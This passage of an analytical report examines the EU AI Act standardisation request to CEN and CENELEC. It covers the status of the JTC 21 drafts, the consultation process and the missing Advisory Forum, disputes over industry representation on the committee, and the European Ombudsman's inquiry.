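| Area in the request | JTC 21 project, July 2026 |
|---|---|
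| Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only |
| Robustness | No major project with this word in its title |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | EN 18286, published |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

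One of the ten areas had a finished standard almost eleven months after the deadline for all of them. The blank for robustness may matter less than it seems, since the data sheet covers only major projects and JTC 21 could address robustness in another standard.

According to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft record-keeping standard went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after its due date of 12 February 2025. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for the quality management standard, CEN and CENELEC will adopt it around 7 February 2027 and it will gain legal effect in mid-May 2027. That would miss the target of late 2026 but still give providers more than six months before the rules start in December 2027. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single precedent, and skipping the formal vote could speed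 up the process. Standards whose drafts reached enquiry after May 2026 may leave providers less time.

On the same estimate, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the standard only three weeks before the request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission could probably still cite it after that date, because the request would have been valid at adoption. Citing a standard adopted after the expiry would be more doubtful, since an opponent could argue that no valid request supported it.

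An extension would require another decision, and the Commission's public list of draft requests contained no draft of one up to April 2026. The last revision took 160 days from notification to adoption. At that speed, the Commission would have to notify a draft by 21 September 2026 to adopt it before the request expires. A decision that changed only the expiry date should be quicker.

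## Who was consulted and how much influence they had

The Commission had to consult several groups in the 160 days between the January 2025 draft and the final request. Only the Member States and the two standards bodies could have stopped the request, and the others had to rely on persuasion. The experts in JTC 21 write the standards themselves, so a company that never commented on the request may still influence them through several employees on that committee.

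### Consultation on the request

| Step | Who could take part | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, 14 January to 11 February 2025 | Anyone with an interest | Suggest changes |
| Consultation | European standards bodies, funded stakeholder organisations, AI Board | Suggest changes |
| Committee opinion | Member States, in the EU's committee on standards | Block adoption |
| Acceptance, within a month of receiving the request | CEN and CENELEC | Accept or refuse, but not amend |

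The EU funds four stakeholder organisations to represent small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC) in standardisation. The AI Board is made up of national government representatives, so the Member States had two chances to comment.

The European Commission states in recital 24 of the 2025 request that the standards bodies, the funded organisations and the AI Board "have been consulted". It had already used the same words in the January draft, on the day the comment period opened. The draft also said that the decision was in accordance with the committee's opinion, though the committee had presumably not yet voted on a text still open for comment. Both recitals look like standard wording that the Commission inserts in advance. In the final decision, they confirm that the consultation and the committee vote took place, but not what anyone asked for or how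 the Member States voted.

The Commission changed the text considerably between January and June, but the recitals don't show who prompted the changes. A group that would have liked a change did not necessarily influence it. The Commission might have dropped the competence criteria for assessors, for example, because a standards body or a government objected, or because its own staff reviewed their checklist again.

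The committee votes by qualified majority under the EU's examination procedure. A negative opinion would have prevented adoption of the request unless the Commission amended the text or won an appeal. The Commission states that the request is in accordance with the committee's opinion, which means the committee approved it.

CEN and CENELEC came last and could not rewrite the request, but a refusal would have left the Commission without anyone to write its standards, so their comments during the consultation probably had more influence than most. It is less clear whether either could have blocked the request alone. Under the January draft, a refusal by CEN "or" CENELEC would have ended the new decision. Article 5 of the final text uses "and" instead, but recital 21 still uses "or".

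CEN and CENELEC evidently accepted the request, although the evidence is indirect and gives no date or vote. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), their technical board decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone any new AI project not directly linked to M/593 "and its amendment" until the public enquiry on the requested standards was complete. In October, CEN-CENELEC presented the acceleration measures as a way to deliver what the Commission had requested under M/593 and M/613. Neither decision would make sense if they had refused the request.

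### The missing Advisory Forum

The Commission did not consult the Advisory Forum, a panel of companies, academics and civil society groups that advises the Commission and the AI Board under Article 67 of the Act. The argument that this made the request defective runs as follows:

1. Under Article 40(2), the Commission "shall consult the Board and relevant stakeholders, including the advisory forum" when it prepares a standardisation request.
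2. The 2025 request is such a request. The Commission could perhaps have disputed this if it had only amended the 2023 request, as it planned in January, but it adopted a complete new one and cited Article 40(2) in the recitals.
3. The forum did not exist on 23 June 2025. The Commission acknowledged this in recital 25, which says that the decision is without prejudice to the need to consult the forum "when this Advisory Forum is established".
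4. The Commission therefore adopted the request without a consultation that the Act requires.

The first three premises are well supported, but the conclusion also requires that the duty to consult already applied, which it probably did not. Under Article 113, the chapter that creates the forum applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 40, which contains the duty, was not due to apply until 2 August 2026. The Commission could also argue that waiting for the forum would have further delayed a request that was already late. EU courts do not annul a decision for every procedural fault, and the Act had already settled most of what the forum could have commented on.

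The Commission is still open to criticism for not consulting the advisory forum. It relied on Article 40(2) to impose duties on CEN and CENELEC, so it is awkward for it to treat the same paragraph as not yet applicable to its own consultation. It also appoints the forum's members, so it was partly responsible for the forum's absence. The same chapter of the Act covers the AI Board, which the Commission was able to consult in time.

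The request is probably valid, but recital 25 is an odd solution. If the duty to consult did not yet apply, the Commission had no need to reserve a later consultation. If it did apply, a later consultation could not fulfil it, because Article 40(2) requires the Commission to consult while it is preparing the request and can still change it.

The later consultation had to wait for the forum to be set up. Applications to join closed in September 2025. Seven months later, civil society groups complained in a letter that the European Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. ECNL (2026), a non-profit that works on the law affecting civil society, published the letter. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency, the first meeting was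 set for 19 June, almost a year after the Commission adopted the request.

Even then the forum was barely ready to give advice. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reported on 7 July that the forum still lacked rules of procedure and co-chairs. The European Commission's page on the forum lists standardisation among its subjects but mentions no consultation on the 2025 request. CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard under that request five days after ECNL's report, so the forum's advice would have come too late to shape that standard.

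The forum might not have represented civil society strongly anyway. ECNL counts 36 non-profit organisations among the 174 appointed members, and fewer may be public-interest groups, since trade associations are often non-profits too. CEN and CENELEC have permanent seats. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, the forum is meant to support the Commission on standardisation requests and common specifications. CEN and CENELEC will therefore help advise the Commission on requests addressed to them, and on the rules it might write to replace their standards.

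### The Commission's review of the drafts in February 2025

While the draft request was open for comment, the Commission was also reviewing the standards themselves. It said in its reply to the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials examined all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025. They came from two units of the AI Office, as well as from the Joint Research Centre and the team that coordinates digital standardisation.

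The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should fit EU law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably. Its requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that two assessors who check the same system get the same result. The reviewers found problems with the drafts' detail, scope, structure and links to each other, which suggests that many drafts were some way from meeting these criteria.

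Some of the texts must have been very rough, because in November 2025, nine months after the review, ETUC reported that working drafts of the standards on datasets and bias were only "tentatively expected" in December. Drafters could learn of problems in such texts from the review, but not whether the finished standards would pass.

The Commission evidently does not apply the whole checklist literally, since it later cited the quality management standard despite the criterion that requirements should concern the product rather than the company.

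The Commission used its own staff for the review and plans to do the same for the final assessment. For other laws, it has used outside consultants. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the anti-lobbying campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, these included Ernst & Young, which also has several representatives in JTC 21. The Commission told the group that Ernst & Young would not assess the AI standards.

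The review gave the European Commission considerable influence over the drafting, even though its seven observers in JTC 21 have no vote. The Commission says the review clarified its expectations, and drafters who want their standards cited will treat those expectations almost as instructions.

### Who sits in JTC 21

The dispute over participation is about JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, not the consultation on the request. Of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory identified as involved in the committee, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies (together 55%), 23 came from academia and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%).

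In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, however, it said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It based this on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

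Both counts have serious weaknesses. Corporate Europe Observatory found most of its names by searching LinkedIn for "JTC21", and could not confirm every membership. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the group missed at least a quarter of them. Consultants also have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their membership, because it can win them clients. This is an obvious reason to suspect bias in the sample, although the group saw no reason to suspect any.

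The questionnaire could be more accurate because it asked the experts directly. But its results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave neither the number of responses nor the exact shares. If company employees were less inclined to answer a survey about diversity, the results would understate their share.

The two results may not conflict, because Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with corporations, while the questionnaire had a category for independents that could include many of them. Counting the 24 consultants with academics and civil society members gives 60 of the 143 people. The published categories leave 29 people unaccounted for. If 12 of those were public officials or independents, the Commission's groups would have 72 people, just over half. The committee could thus have a corporate or a non-corporate majority, depending on how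 one counts the consultants. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent, so outsiders cannot tell which count is fairer.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. Unlike the national delegations, the funded stakeholder organisations do not vote on the drafts. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies, while a small firm will usually join one. Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, so Corporate Europe Observatory's figures for those committees are more reliable than its LinkedIn count. Industry had 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands and more than half in France. In Britain, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, civil society had two of the 89 members.

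The group also reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present their country's agreed position, which limits their influence, but someone with the time to lead a delegation probably also has the time to shape that position. An anonymous official on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

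Other interests hold some important positions. According to the European Commission, SBS chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ECOS mostly monitors the work. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, which must cover all their standardisation work, not only AI.

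The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest test of corporate influence so far. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard. They failed because the Commission rejected the text, but the observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

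### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model.

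The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she said the Commission's denial of responsibility for the process and its results seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

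In its reply, the European Commission accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting, but left the technical content to the standards bodies. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and much of the technical expertise.

This is a fair objection to the conflict rule, but it doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, because that would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. A list of members probably wouldn't reduce sales of standards, and some national bodies already publish their members. The Commission had a better argument for keeping minutes and drafts confidential, since these have no legal effect and the standards bodies have a commercial interest in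 them.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho welcomed the explanations on monitoring and inclusiveness but asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

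The finding probably does not settle the argument about the Advisory Forum, because the opening letter asked 13 questions, none of them about the Forum, and mentioned only the 2023 request.

The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the Commission says that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are for them to decide. However, the Commission already requires them in the 2025 request to report on how they involve small firms and civil society. In a future request, it could ask them for a public breakdown of the experts by interest, with consultants listed separately, though they would be free to refuse.
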